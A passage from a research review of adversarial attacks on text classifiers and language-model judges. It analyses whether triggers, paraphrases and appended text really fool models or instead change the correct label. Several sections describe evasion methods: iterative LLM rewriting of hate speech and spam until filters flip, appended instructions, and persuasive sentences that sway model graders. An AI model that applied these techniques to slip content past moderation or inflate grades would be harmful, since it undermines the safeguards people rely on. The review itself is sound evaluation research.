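The natural triggers are weaker in every row, and the gap is widest for three-word triggers on positive reviews. Selecting for fluency explains little of this gap. When Song and colleagues dropped the GPT-2 term and chose the most damaging trigger, accuracy on negative reviews fell only from 8.6% to 7.7%, while the GPT-2 loss rose from 6.65 to 8.88. Fluency and damage were almost uncorrelated among the 256 candidates for those reviews, so most of the lost strength must come from limiting the search to what the generator can produce.

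They then asked crowdworkers whether texts seemed natural. Five workers judged each text, with 225 texts of each kind drawn from the sentiment and inference tasks.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 83.1% | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| With a natural trigger | 44.3% | 50.5% | 5.2% |
| With an earlier trigger | 22.8% | 72.0% | 5.2% |

Workers judged attacked texts natural nearly twice as often with the new triggers, but still little more than half as often as untouched texts. When they compared two triggers alone, they preferred the new one 77.8% of the time. The figure fell to 61.2% when each trigger was attached to a text, where even a phrase in acceptable English can look wrong, for example at the start of an unrelated film review.

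Added words may bother readers of longer documents less. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, added a three-word trigger to the end of news articles. This cut a fake-news detector's accuracy from 75% overall to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones. They asked 78 people to spend at least a minute on an article and rate its readability from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 8.2 to 7.5 for 100-word articles and from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word ones, stayed the same at 250 words, and rose slightly at 50. But three odd words can hardly make a 500-word article hard to read, and the raters did not have to say whether they had noticed them.

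### What filters catch

A filter could reject texts containing rare words. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times each in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. A filter could also reject text with a high GPT-2 loss, which means the language model assigns it a low probability. The natural triggers were closer to ordinary text on both measures. In the inference task, their loss was even lower than that of the original sentences, so a filter that rejects only improbable text would tend to pass them.

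Grammar checkers barely distinguished the natural triggers from the earlier ones. For sentiment, one checker found errors in 12.5% of the words in the natural triggers and 15.6% in the earlier ones. Each set has only 32 words, so the difference is one error. Song and colleagues also compared averages without running a complete filter, so their results don't show how many attacks a filter would stop or how much ordinary text it would block.

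The similarity scores that researchers use to check paraphrases stop only some of these attacks. Le and colleagues found that two-word triggers cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy to below 3%. Removing the altered texts that failed a similarity threshold raised accuracy to only 28% to 30%. In practice, defenders don't have the original text for this comparison, so Le and colleagues also measured how much an incoming text's meaning changed without its first few words. This check caught 76% of attacks on one film-review classifier but wrongly flagged 48% of ordinary reviews.

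Their own defence does not depend on how the trigger reads. They train the classifier to respond strongly to a few chosen "trapdoor" words, so that an attacker's search tends to find those words or similar ones. A second model checks for the classifier's characteristic response to them. The defence detected about 99% of attacks by people who did not know about the trapdoors, but it did much worse when the attacker had access to the second model.

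Excluding word fragments from the search can also make a trigger harder to spot. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, attacked a classifier that detects unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. An eight-part string beginning with the word fragment "##purchased" lowered its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Excluding fragments weakened the attack slightly. Nineteen participants tried to pick out the altered sentence from four, and their accuracy was 21% higher on average when the search had allowed fragments. Participants said that apparent spelling mistakes stood out in legal text.

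The newest method, from *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), accepts only phrases that follow a common sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and uses GPT-2 to penalise improbable ones. Phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%, and phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality" lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%. Repeated retraining on new triggers raised accuracy on attacked negative reviews from 3% to 49%, with no loss on ordinary ones.

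These triggers are grammatical, but they express strong opinions. A person who reads "irredeemably disgusting garbage" before a favourable review could reasonably call the whole text mixed or negative. Even "bad bad bad", which the researchers tried as a simple comparison, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not test their triggers on readers, so the 4% cannot be compared directly with results from searches that barred sentiment words. A list of barred words does not exclude every sentiment word, since "riveting" and "blessed" both appear in triggers that Song and colleagues made using one.

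### When the added words change the correct answer

In natural language inference, even a trigger with no opinion in it can change the correct label. Consider this invented example:

- Premise: A man is playing a guitar on stage.
- Hypothesis: A man is playing an instrument.

The label is entailment. One of Song and colleagues' triggers is "he was jailed", which makes the hypothesis "he was jailed a man is playing an instrument". If a reader takes this as two statements, that someone was jailed and that a man is playing an instrument, the premise supports only the second. "Neutral" is then the better answer, and a model that switches to it is correct. A reader who dismisses the first three words as noise would still choose entailment.

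This trigger lowered accuracy on entailment examples from 89.8% to 0.06%. Accuracy here counts every answer other than entailment as an error, and Song and colleagues do not report which labels the model chose instead. They asked readers whether the attacked texts were natural but not which label the texts should have, so they did not measure validity.

The objection does not apply equally to all three labels. If the trigger adds a claim to the hypothesis, entailment remains correct only if the premise supports that claim too, which is rare when the claim was chosen without reference to the premise. A contradiction remains a contradiction, because a premise that rules out the original hypothesis also rules out the hypothesis with a claim added. A neutral pair stays neutral unless the new claim conflicts with the premise. The table compares this reasoning with the results for eight-word triggers.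 The last column gives results for the most damaging of 256 random phrases from the generator, which Song and colleagues chose without using the gradient.

| Original label | Should the label change? | No trigger | Natural trigger | Random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Usually | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Neutral | Only if the claim conflicts with the premise | 86.5% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
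| Contradiction | No | 79.8% | 26.8% | 42.8% |

Song and colleagues conclude from the random phrases that entailment and neutral examples are easy to attack. For entailment, the simpler explanation is that adding almost any new claim makes the original label wrong. The results for neutral examples are less clear because the trigger used on them, "the man drowned in hospital and died in", would conflict with many premises about living people but not all. The best evidence of real mistakes is the fall from 79.8% to 26.8% on contradictions, where an extra claim gives no reason to change the answer.

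Wallace and colleagues suggest another reason why contradictions are harder to attack. Models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap for every pair. Both explanations could be right. The same objection applies to their "nobody" trigger. It made one model label 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions, but a reader who takes "nobody a man is playing an instrument" to mean that nobody is playing would also call it a contradiction. The word is also strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so the model may have relied on that association rather than the sentence's meaning.

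Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied the problem in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They found that 8 of the 18 most effective one-word triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". They argued that putting "none" in front of a supported claim can turn it into one that the evidence actually refutes.

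They then changed the search to favour triggers that kept the claim's meaning, as judged by a similarity model. Only one of the 18 best triggers was now a negation. On supported claims that the attack tried to make the model label as refuted, ordinary triggers had cut the model's F1 from 0.938 to 0.060. The new triggers cut it only to 0.702, so about three quarters of the apparent damage disappeared. But the similarity requirement may also have excluded triggers that would have left the claim's correct label unchanged, so we can't conclude that three quarters of the original errors were actually correct answers. The 0.702 is also an average over ten triggers whose effects varied widely.

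Atanasova and colleagues also had GPT-2 write complete claims around the triggers, then labelled the claims by hand. These labels often differed from the intended ones, with an F1 of only about 0.59 between the two. The counts they report suggest that they scored the fact checker against the hand-assigned labels. Its F1 was 0.635 on claims built around the meaning-preserving triggers, compared with 0.866 on the original claims, so it made many errors even when judged against a person's labels.

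### Adding a statement that is always true

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, avoid the problem by adding a tautology, "and true is true", to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI, another inference dataset. The addition is always true, so the new hypothesis is true in exactly the same cases as the old one, and all three labels stay correct. They chose a tautology partly because sentences like Jia and Liang's would not preserve the label in an inference task.

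The researchers also had three annotators label altered pairs, and their answers agreed with the original labels 91% of the time. When the researchers instead added the tautology five times to the premise, agreement was 85%. The researchers consider these rates similar to those for the original dataset, although they did not have the same annotators label unaltered pairs. They report no agreement figure for another version of the test, which adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.

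Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same tests on newer models. The table includes the 2018 model that did best on unaltered pairs.

| Model | Unaltered | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2018 model | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
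| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% |

Adding "and true is true" lowered the three newer models' scores by 18 to 26 points. This drop is far smaller than the near-total failure that triggers caused on entailment examples, but it is much better evidence of model error, because the phrase does not change the correct label, as readers mostly confirmed.

Most of BERT's errors were entailments that it labelled neutral, as if the tautology were a new claim that the premise did not support. RoBERTa mostly made the opposite error, labelling neutral pairs as entailments.

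Retraining helped only with the exact words used in training. After Naik and colleagues trained a simple model on pairs containing "and false is not true", its accuracy on test pairs with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When the test pairs used the tautology "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%.

Aspillaga and colleagues added the tautology "and true is true" to the hypothesis up to five times. XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20% with one copy, then unexpectedly rose with each further copy until it was almost back to its original level. The other models behaved similarly. Five copies would surely look stranger to a person than one, but they reduced the models' accuracy less.

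## Do large language models used as classifiers make the same mistakes?

The classifiers that made mistakes on "and true is true" had all been trained on large sets of labelled sentence pairs. A large language model can do the same task without being trained on it. The user writes an instruction, adds the text and asks for one of a fixed set of answers. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing language models, gives the example of a film review prompt that tells the model to label a sentence as positive or negative and answer with exactly one of those words. The model generates its answer as it would continue any other text, and a short program converts the answer into a label. This is called zero-shot classification because the instruction contains no worked examples.

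A large language model probably makes different mistakes from a small classifier. It should depend less on the quirks of any one dataset, such as the link between "nobody" and contradiction, and its training data contains far more ways of phrasing the same thing. But it receives the instruction and the text together, so an added sentence can act as a new instruction, which can't happen with a small classifier because it doesn't follow instructions.

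Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested this kind of addition on two models from 2024. It changed Llama-3-70B's label for 38% to 100% of the texts, depending on the task, but GPT-4o's for no more than 6%. They attribute the difference to OpenAI training GPT-4o to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's text. They also say that people would easily notice the additions, which is plausible, but they did not test this with human readers.

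### Small edits

Changes made without guidance barely affected either model. Sultana and colleagues ran an earlier attack in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases a text without information about why the classifier chose its label. Even with the attack's similarity filters switched off, it succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts in any task. In 2018, SCPN's paraphrases, also made without feedback, had caused errors on 34% to 42% of examples. But the tasks were different, and a spam message or an abusive comment often contains several signs of what it is, so one rewording may leave plenty of them intact.

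Smaller models lose more accuracy when an attacker chooses edits to fool them specifically. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using the target model's probabilities for the four answers to guide their choice of edits. Word replacements aimed at Qwen2-7B cut its accuracy from 74% to 52%. On the same edited questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points and Mistral-7B lost 8. Kostić and colleagues found a similar average loss when they replaced words with synonyms without targeting any model.

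Automatic rules on similarity and grammar, rather than human readers, screened the edits. The other two models' results offer a rough substitute for a human check, because an edit that spoils a question or changes its correct answer should tend to make every model get it wrong. Perhaps 8 or 9 of Qwen's 22 lost points could therefore come from damaged questions. The rest are more likely to be errors specific to Qwen.

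Dubrovsky and colleagues then required the edits to leave the other models' answers correct. Qwen2-7B's accuracy fell to 47%, below Mistral-7B's 51%, although it had started 15 points ahead. Paraphrasing whole sentences reduced accuracy less. Choosing the most harmful of several paraphrases lowered the accuracy of a later model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 81% to 75%, and training the paraphraser on its own successes lowered it to 71%. When the researchers relaxed the requirement that the other models stay correct, the paraphrases often changed the meaning of the original question.

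Scores on ready-made collections of adversarial examples are harder to interpret. Adversarial GLUE has 576 items, including SCPN paraphrases and sentences made with T3, and *aiXamine* gives them to chat models as plain instructions. Its successor, AdvGLUE++, has 38,054 items, but they come only from word-level attacks on Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, three open models from 2023. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) still uses AdvGLUE++ to measure how much accuracy a model loses under attack. A newer model could score well only because edits chosen to fool a 2023 model don't transfer to it, and since the attacks are all word-level, the score doesn't measure resistance to paraphrase or concatenation.

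A low score can be misleading too, because a test sentence may be ambiguous. *aiXamine* prints an Adversarial GLUE sentence that reads "this casting travesty transcends our preconceived vision of the holy republic". A reader could defend either label, since "travesty" is an insult and the rest is praise.

### Rewriting abuse until it passes

Sultana and colleagues had much more success when a language model worked out what to change. In their main attack, the model explains why the classifier gave a text its label, then writes an instruction for avoiding that label. It rewrites the text by following the instruction and scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The process repeats until the label changes and the similarity score reaches 7 (6 when Llama does the scoring), for at most eight rounds. The same model performed all these steps and was also the classifier under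 attack.

The table gives the success rate on texts that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

| Text | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 100% |

The rates are highest on tasks where the rewrites are least likely to be valid. One tweet rated somebody out of ten and called them a sexist name. Following its own instruction to keep the meaning but remove "any hateful or offensive language", the model rewrote the tweet as "this person is a 6". Most readers would probably no longer call that hateful, so the classifier was right to change its label.

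Sultana and colleagues report that every successful rewrite of a hateful tweet also fooled a separate hate-speech classifier, and they take this as evidence that the attack transfers between models. A simpler explanation is that the rewritten tweets were no longer hateful, since they acknowledge that many rewrites were less aggressive than the originals.

They suggest that language models react too strongly to slang. Their example is a sentence advising people not to use a sexist insult. Detoxify, a smaller classifier trained to detect toxicity, gave the sentence a toxicity score of 0.966. This is good evidence of a familiar fault in small classifiers, but not good evidence that GPT-4o shares it.

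No people rated the rewrites, so the only check on meaning was the model's similarity score. GPT-4o gave its hate-speech rewrites an average of 8.6 out of 10, higher than for toxic comments, text messages or political claims. The rewritten tweet keeps the statement that someone is a 6, so some credit for similarity is reasonable, but it leaves out the part that determined the correct label.

Sultana and colleagues chose a language model to judge similarity because older measures miss plain contradictions. BERTScore, for example, gave 0.96 out of 1 to a pair of sentences calling the same project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". GPT-4o gave the pair 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score. Llama was less reliable, and in a simpler version of the attack it gave high scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

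The meaning of a cut-off such as 7 therefore depends on the scoring model, and even on its version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that upgrading a model to a newer version could shift scores by up to 13% of the scale.

The spam results are more credible, because a message can change a good deal and still be spam. One original message gave a number to call about a "customer service announcement". The rewrite gave the same number to call, but about a change to the reader's monthly subscription. The meaning changed, but the message was still spam with the same purpose. Many other rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to fill these in again, which might alert the filter.

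For political claims, a small rewording can change what has to be checked. One false claim was that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to the solar company Solyndra. In the rewrite, he "supported" it. He could have supported a decision he had no part in making, so the evidence against the first claim does not refute the second.

### Hedged claims and fact-checking pipelines

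Many fact-checking systems search for evidence and then compare the claim with it, so a rewritten claim can cause errors at either stage. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four such systems with 500 political claims. One GPT-4o agent rewrote each claim, and another revised the first agent's instructions after every failure. The agents had ten attempts per claim and saw only whether the system called it true or false.

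The success rates appear to be shares of the claims that each system classified correctly before the attack. The accuracy after the attack is an estimate based on that reading. The last column gives the success rate when GPT-4o simplified each rewrite before the system classified it.

| System | Accuracy before | Attack success | Accuracy after | Success after simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 86.2% | 20.0% | 69% | 10.4% |
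| ICL (Qwen2-VL-72B) | 71.2% | 30.4% | 50% | 10.6% |
| Verifact (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.4% | 40.3% | 49% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster (keyword matching) | 61.0% | 97.0% | 2% | 58.3% |

ClaimBuster is an older system, and its score collapsed partly because Bethany and colleagues marked it wrong whenever it replied that it had too little information. It often gave this reply to reworded claims. A user who saw it would at least know that the system had not reached a verdict.

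Word-level and character-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three newer systems. These attacks need the classifier's probabilities, which the systems don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues built them against a substitute model, RoBERTa. Edits made for RoBERTa rarely transferred to the newer systems, but edits made for those systems might still work. The rewriting attack achieved most of its success without revising the instructions. The first agent alone, with the same ten attempts, succeeded on 15% to 36% of claims.

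Each rewrite had to pass two similarity thresholds, a GPT-4o check that the central assertion was unchanged, and a GPT-4o-mini check that the text was coherent. To help set the thresholds, three people had judged whether 200 other pairs of claims had the same meaning. Their agreement was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Nobody rated the rewrites that fooled the systems, and Bethany and colleagues leave that to future work.

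That omission matters because the successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, were harder to read, and contained more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Such words can change whether a claim is true, although Bethany and colleagues describe the changes as stylistic. If "The senator voted to cut pensions" is false, "The senator reportedly voted to cut pensions" is still true if someone reported it. About 85% of the claims in the dataset were false, so the goal of most attacks was to get a false claim accepted. A hedge can do that by making the claim more nearly true.

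Simplifying the text cut the attack's success by 40% to 65%. The instructions for simplifying included removing ambiguous qualifiers. This corrects the system's mistake if the qualifiers were only stylistic, but if they changed the claim, the system now classifies something the writer did not say. Only people comparing the successful rewrites with the originals could determine how often each happens.

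The dataset's imbalance also affects the comparison between systems. A system that labeled every claim false would have been correct for about 85% of claims, nearly matching Perplexity, and no rewrite of a false claim could have changed its answer. Some of Perplexity's apparent resistance could therefore come from a tendency to label claims false.

### Paraphrased abstracts and model reviewers

The best human check among these experiments comes from an attack on models that review scientific papers. These models give a score instead of a category, but rewording an abstract shouldn't change the score because it doesn't change the merit of the research. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers and gave them the instructions that five conferences give to human reviewers. For each conference, he collected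 128 papers that it had not accepted and the models had scored below half the maximum.

The attack changes only the abstract. An attacking language model writes eight paraphrases, the reviewer scores the paper with each one, and the attacking model receives the scores before writing eight more. After 32 rounds, the attack keeps the paraphrase with the highest average score. Each paraphrase must pass a BERTScore threshold of 0.85 and must not be much less predictable to a language model than the original.

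With Sonnet 4 writing the paraphrases, the average score under the ICLR conference's instructions rose from 4.2 out of 10 to between 6.0 and 6.4, depending on whether Sonnet 4 saw the whole paper or only the abstract. Under the NeurIPS instructions, it rose from 2.3 out of 6 to between 4.5 and 4.7. An equal number of paraphrases written without feedback raised the score to only 4.6 under the ICLR instructions and 2.5 under the NeurIPS instructions.

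Part of the increase could be luck, because review scores vary from one run to the next and the highest of more than 250 noisy averages will tend to be too high. Kaneko also scored the winning abstracts with models that had not taken part in the search, which removes this problem. Averaged over the conferences, the original papers scored 2.7. The model that had guided the search gave the attacked papers 4.2 to 4.5, and the other models gave them 3.2 to 3.8. About a third to three fifths of the gain therefore remained when other models did the scoring, which is good evidence that the models share a weakness.

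Three doctoral students compared 64 paraphrased abstracts with their originals, using a scale from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (exactly the same). Their average scores were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8 for the attacking paraphrases, and 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5 for ordinary ones. Both kinds were about equally natural. Optimising against the reviewer did not visibly harm the meaning more than ordinary paraphrasing did, unlike in Roth and colleagues' experiment, where far fewer of the trained paraphraser's successes kept the original label.

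However, the averages don't show that the abstracts were equivalent. If no student gave a 0, students saw some difference in meaning in about a quarter of their ratings of the attacking paraphrases. A paraphrase that stated a result slightly more strongly would count as partially different, and that difference could justifiably influence a reviewer.

Kaneko also compared the models' scores with human reviewers' scores for the ICLR papers. The models scored the original papers 0.4 points lower than the reviewers had, and the attacked papers roughly one to two points higher. The reviewers saw only the original abstracts. A clearer or more confident abstract might have raised their scores too, but probably not by two points if the rest of the paper stayed the same.

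### Irrelevant text in graded answers

Concatenation seems to have less effect on recent graders. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system their company, Acuity Insights, built to grade short answers about handling situations at work or in a study group. Models from the GPT-5 series detect relevant behaviour in an answer, such as suggesting a compromise, and a simpler model trained on human ratings turns the findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan appended text to 545 students' answers and had the system grade them again.

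| Text added to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| A summary of the situation | 3.12 |
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |

The two irrelevant additions made almost no difference to scores on average, even though the summary made answers 77% longer. Individual scores may have changed more. Repeating the answer lowered the score, whereas this had raised an older transformer-based grader's scores by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale. The stock phrase raised the score slightly. It describes a way of handling the situation, so a human grader might also have given it some credit, but this wasn't tested because people rated only the original answers.

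Misspelling affected the same system surprisingly little. When Walsh and Ivan changed each character with a probability of 30%, the average score fell only to 2.98. They give an example of a sentence with this much damage, in which "errors" became "errgprs", and say that a person might barely be able to read it. The model may be more robust than human readers in this case, which is the opposite of what is usually assumed about adversarial text.

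Additions that appeal to the grader can have more effect than irrelevant ones. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, inserted persuasive sentences into wrong solutions to maths problems and had 14 models score them from 0 to 5. One sentence claimed that 93% of people agreed with the solution. Another, an appeal to consistency, said the solution reflected reasoning the grader had consistently supported. The appeal to consistency produced the largest increase, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's average on one set of competition problems by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant model, with increases of up to 4.2%. Appeals to pity often failed, and lowered one large model's scores by as much as 3%.

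People vetted the solutions before the test, but all the reported scores come from models, so it isn't clear how much the persuasion would have swayed a teacher. GPT-3.5-turbo's generous grading is also a larger problem than its response to persuasion. It gave these deliberately wrong solutions a score of about 4 out of 5 before any persuasion, which is too high even if a solution with one slip deserves some partial credit.

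*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also found that irrelevant information barely changed the F1 of most language models that judge whether requests are safe. However, filters that guard chat systems can be sensitive to added text too.

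## How often do readers lose the original meaning or notice the alteration?

Most of the human tests described so far covered a single attack and used their own readers, questions and pass marks, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies have tested several attacks in the same way. The study that covered the most attacks produced the Adversarial GLUE benchmark.

### What the 10% in Adversarial GLUE means

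Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Five methods change individual words, three rewrite sentences, two add irrelevant text, and four supply examples that people wrote, corrected or built from templates. The eight methods that change words or rewrite sentences had to pass a filter with four steps:

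1. Build each example against one of three models (BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models), and keep it only if it also fools the other two.
2. Drop any word-level example in which more than 15% of the words changed. For rewritten sentences, keep those most similar to the original by an automatic score.
3. Have five crowdworkers label each remaining example, and drop it unless at least four agree.
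4. Drop it if the label they agree on is not the original one.

About 10% of the successful attacks survived screening. Two automatic steps removed most of the examples before anyone read them, according to the breakdown by Wang and colleagues, which contradicts their statement that the other 90% or so changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The table gives averages for the five word-level attacks, the only ones with a full breakdown. The last column shows the share of examples kept among those that workers read.

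| Task | Removed automatically | Workers disagreed | Label changed | Kept | Kept, of those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| Inference (RTE) | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
| Are the two questions the same? (QQP) | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 32% |

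Readers therefore accepted between 29% and 47% of the examples they saw, not 10%. Even these figures understate the share of valid examples, because unaltered text can also fail to get four matching votes out of five. On unaltered examples, individual workers gave the correct label 89% of the time for sentiment and 80% for MNLI. If their votes were independent, about 91% of unaltered sentiment sentences and 75% of unaltered MNLI pairs would pass, which is still much higher than the rate for attacked examples.

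The automatic steps also affect which examples reach the workers. An edit that changes the correct label should tend to fool all three models, so the first step may concentrate invalid examples. The 15% limit has the opposite effect because it removes the most heavily altered texts. The acceptance rates therefore don't describe an attack's ordinary output.

Workers accepted a far larger share of examples from TextBugger, which mostly introduces typos, than from the other four word-level attacks. They accepted 78% of TextBugger's sentiment examples and 65% of its MNLI examples, compared with 35% to 50% of the other attacks' sentiment examples and 17% to 23% of their MNLI examples. Readers can usually tell which word a misspelling stands for, whereas a bad synonym replaces the original with a different word.

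### Paraphrases, T3 and added text in the benchmark

SCPN and T3 were two of the sentence-level attacks. In this benchmark, T3 alters the original sentence, for example by changing "has" to "had", instead of adding a new one, so its results are evidence about rewriting, not concatenation. The table shows how often each attack fooled the models and what share of its successful examples remained after all four steps.

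| Task | SCPN success | SCPN kept | T3 success | T3 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 65.4% | 10.5% | 97.7% | 10.7% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 87.7% | 7.7% | 91.2% | 3.7% |
| Inference (RTE) | 88.5% | 9.4% | 92.4% | 7.7% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 67.4% | 5.8% | 96.4% | 7.8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 44.4% | 3.4% | 48.2% | 3.0% |

For these attacks, Wang and colleagues don't separate the examples lost to automatic filtering from those lost to human filtering, so the "kept" columns can't be compared with the 77% of judgments that matched the original label in SCPN's own sentiment test. Agreement between workers is more informative, and it shows that they often could not agree on the label of a rewritten text. Kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, was between 0.60 and 0.74 on unaltered examples, but before human filtering it was only 0.12 to 0.43 for SCPN and 0.07 to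 0.33 for T3.

Some changes in meaning got past the filter. One published example starts with two different questions, "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?". A syntactic attack appears to have turned the first into "You can learn MMA at 24?". Both questions are now about age 24, but the benchmark still labels them as different in meaning and counts a model as wrong if it labels them the same.

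The filter also doesn't test whether a text makes sense. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept ungrammatical examples if workers agreed on the label. One negative review originally began "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film". The altered version begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film" and then treats "i'll bet the video game" as a name.

The added distractions are tautologies, such as "and true is true", and random links and usernames. Wang and colleagues treat them as valid by definition and did not put them through the human filter, so the benchmark has no data on how readers judged them. They make up 1,013 of its 4,978 test items. The 91% agreement that Naik and colleagues found does not cover "and false is not true", which the benchmark also uses.

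All ten models Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the distractions than on the syntactic rewrites. BERT's accuracy, for example, was 24% on distractions and 45% on rewrites. The assumption that the labels stayed correct is reasonable for a random link at the end of a film review. But Wang and colleagues left these additions out of the duplicate-question task because they might affect whether two questions mean the same thing.

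### Nine ways of substituting words

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest study of how readers perceive these attacks. They used nine word-substitution attacks to fool sentiment classifiers trained on film and business reviews, then showed the altered reviews to 378 people, 200 recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest through social media and university networks.

Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time and in random order. The texts had at most 50 words, and the attacks had changed up to 40% of the words in the altered ones. Participants then saw four more altered texts, first alone and then beside their originals. The two ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is better.

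| Attack | Label kept | Called computer-altered | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | Not applicable |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
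| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |

Readers mislabelled 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. The error rate varied widely between attacks. For four of them it did not differ significantly from the rate for the originals, while readers labelled texts from BAE and CLARE little better than chance.

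BAE and CLARE produced some of the clearer and less suspicious texts, but these often meant the opposite of the original. This is because both attacks use a language model that fills in blanks with words that fit the surrounding sentence, and Wang and colleagues point out that such a model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For example, both "dreadful" and "delightful" fit in "the film was ___."

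An altered text can therefore keep its label without seeming natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report how many altered texts both kept their label and seemed natural. Readers gave the right label to 71.9% and took 39.7% for human writing, so between 12% and 40% of judgments must have met both conditions. For the originals, the same calculation gives 67% to 79%.

### What made readers suspicious

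Readers judged 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear" to be computer-altered, but only 26% of those they found "very clear". Changing more words made a text less clear and more suspicious. FGA and IGA may change at most 20% of the words, half the limit for the other attacks, which probably made their texts clearer and less suspicious. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label, perhaps because one badly chosen word can reverse a review's meaning while several harmless changes may leave it intact.

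Readers were fairly good at finding the changes. When they knew how many words a program had replaced, they picked out 52% of them. Random guessing would have found about a quarter, judging by how many words the attacks had changed in these texts.

The results on grammar are harder to believe. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors. They also report that readers saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words, whereas an automatic grammar checker found more. A coding mistake probably explains these results. The questionnaire item was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant the reader saw no errors, but the researchers seem to have counted "yes" as a report of errors.

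The comparison between attacks supports the possibility that the scale for errors in text read alone is reversed. CLARE scores highest for errors when readers saw the text alone but lowest for errors added when they saw it beside the original, and BERT-Attack shows the opposite pattern. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.91. If the first scale is reversed, the results fit the expectation that bad grammar makes readers more suspicious.

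### What carries over to paraphrase and concatenation

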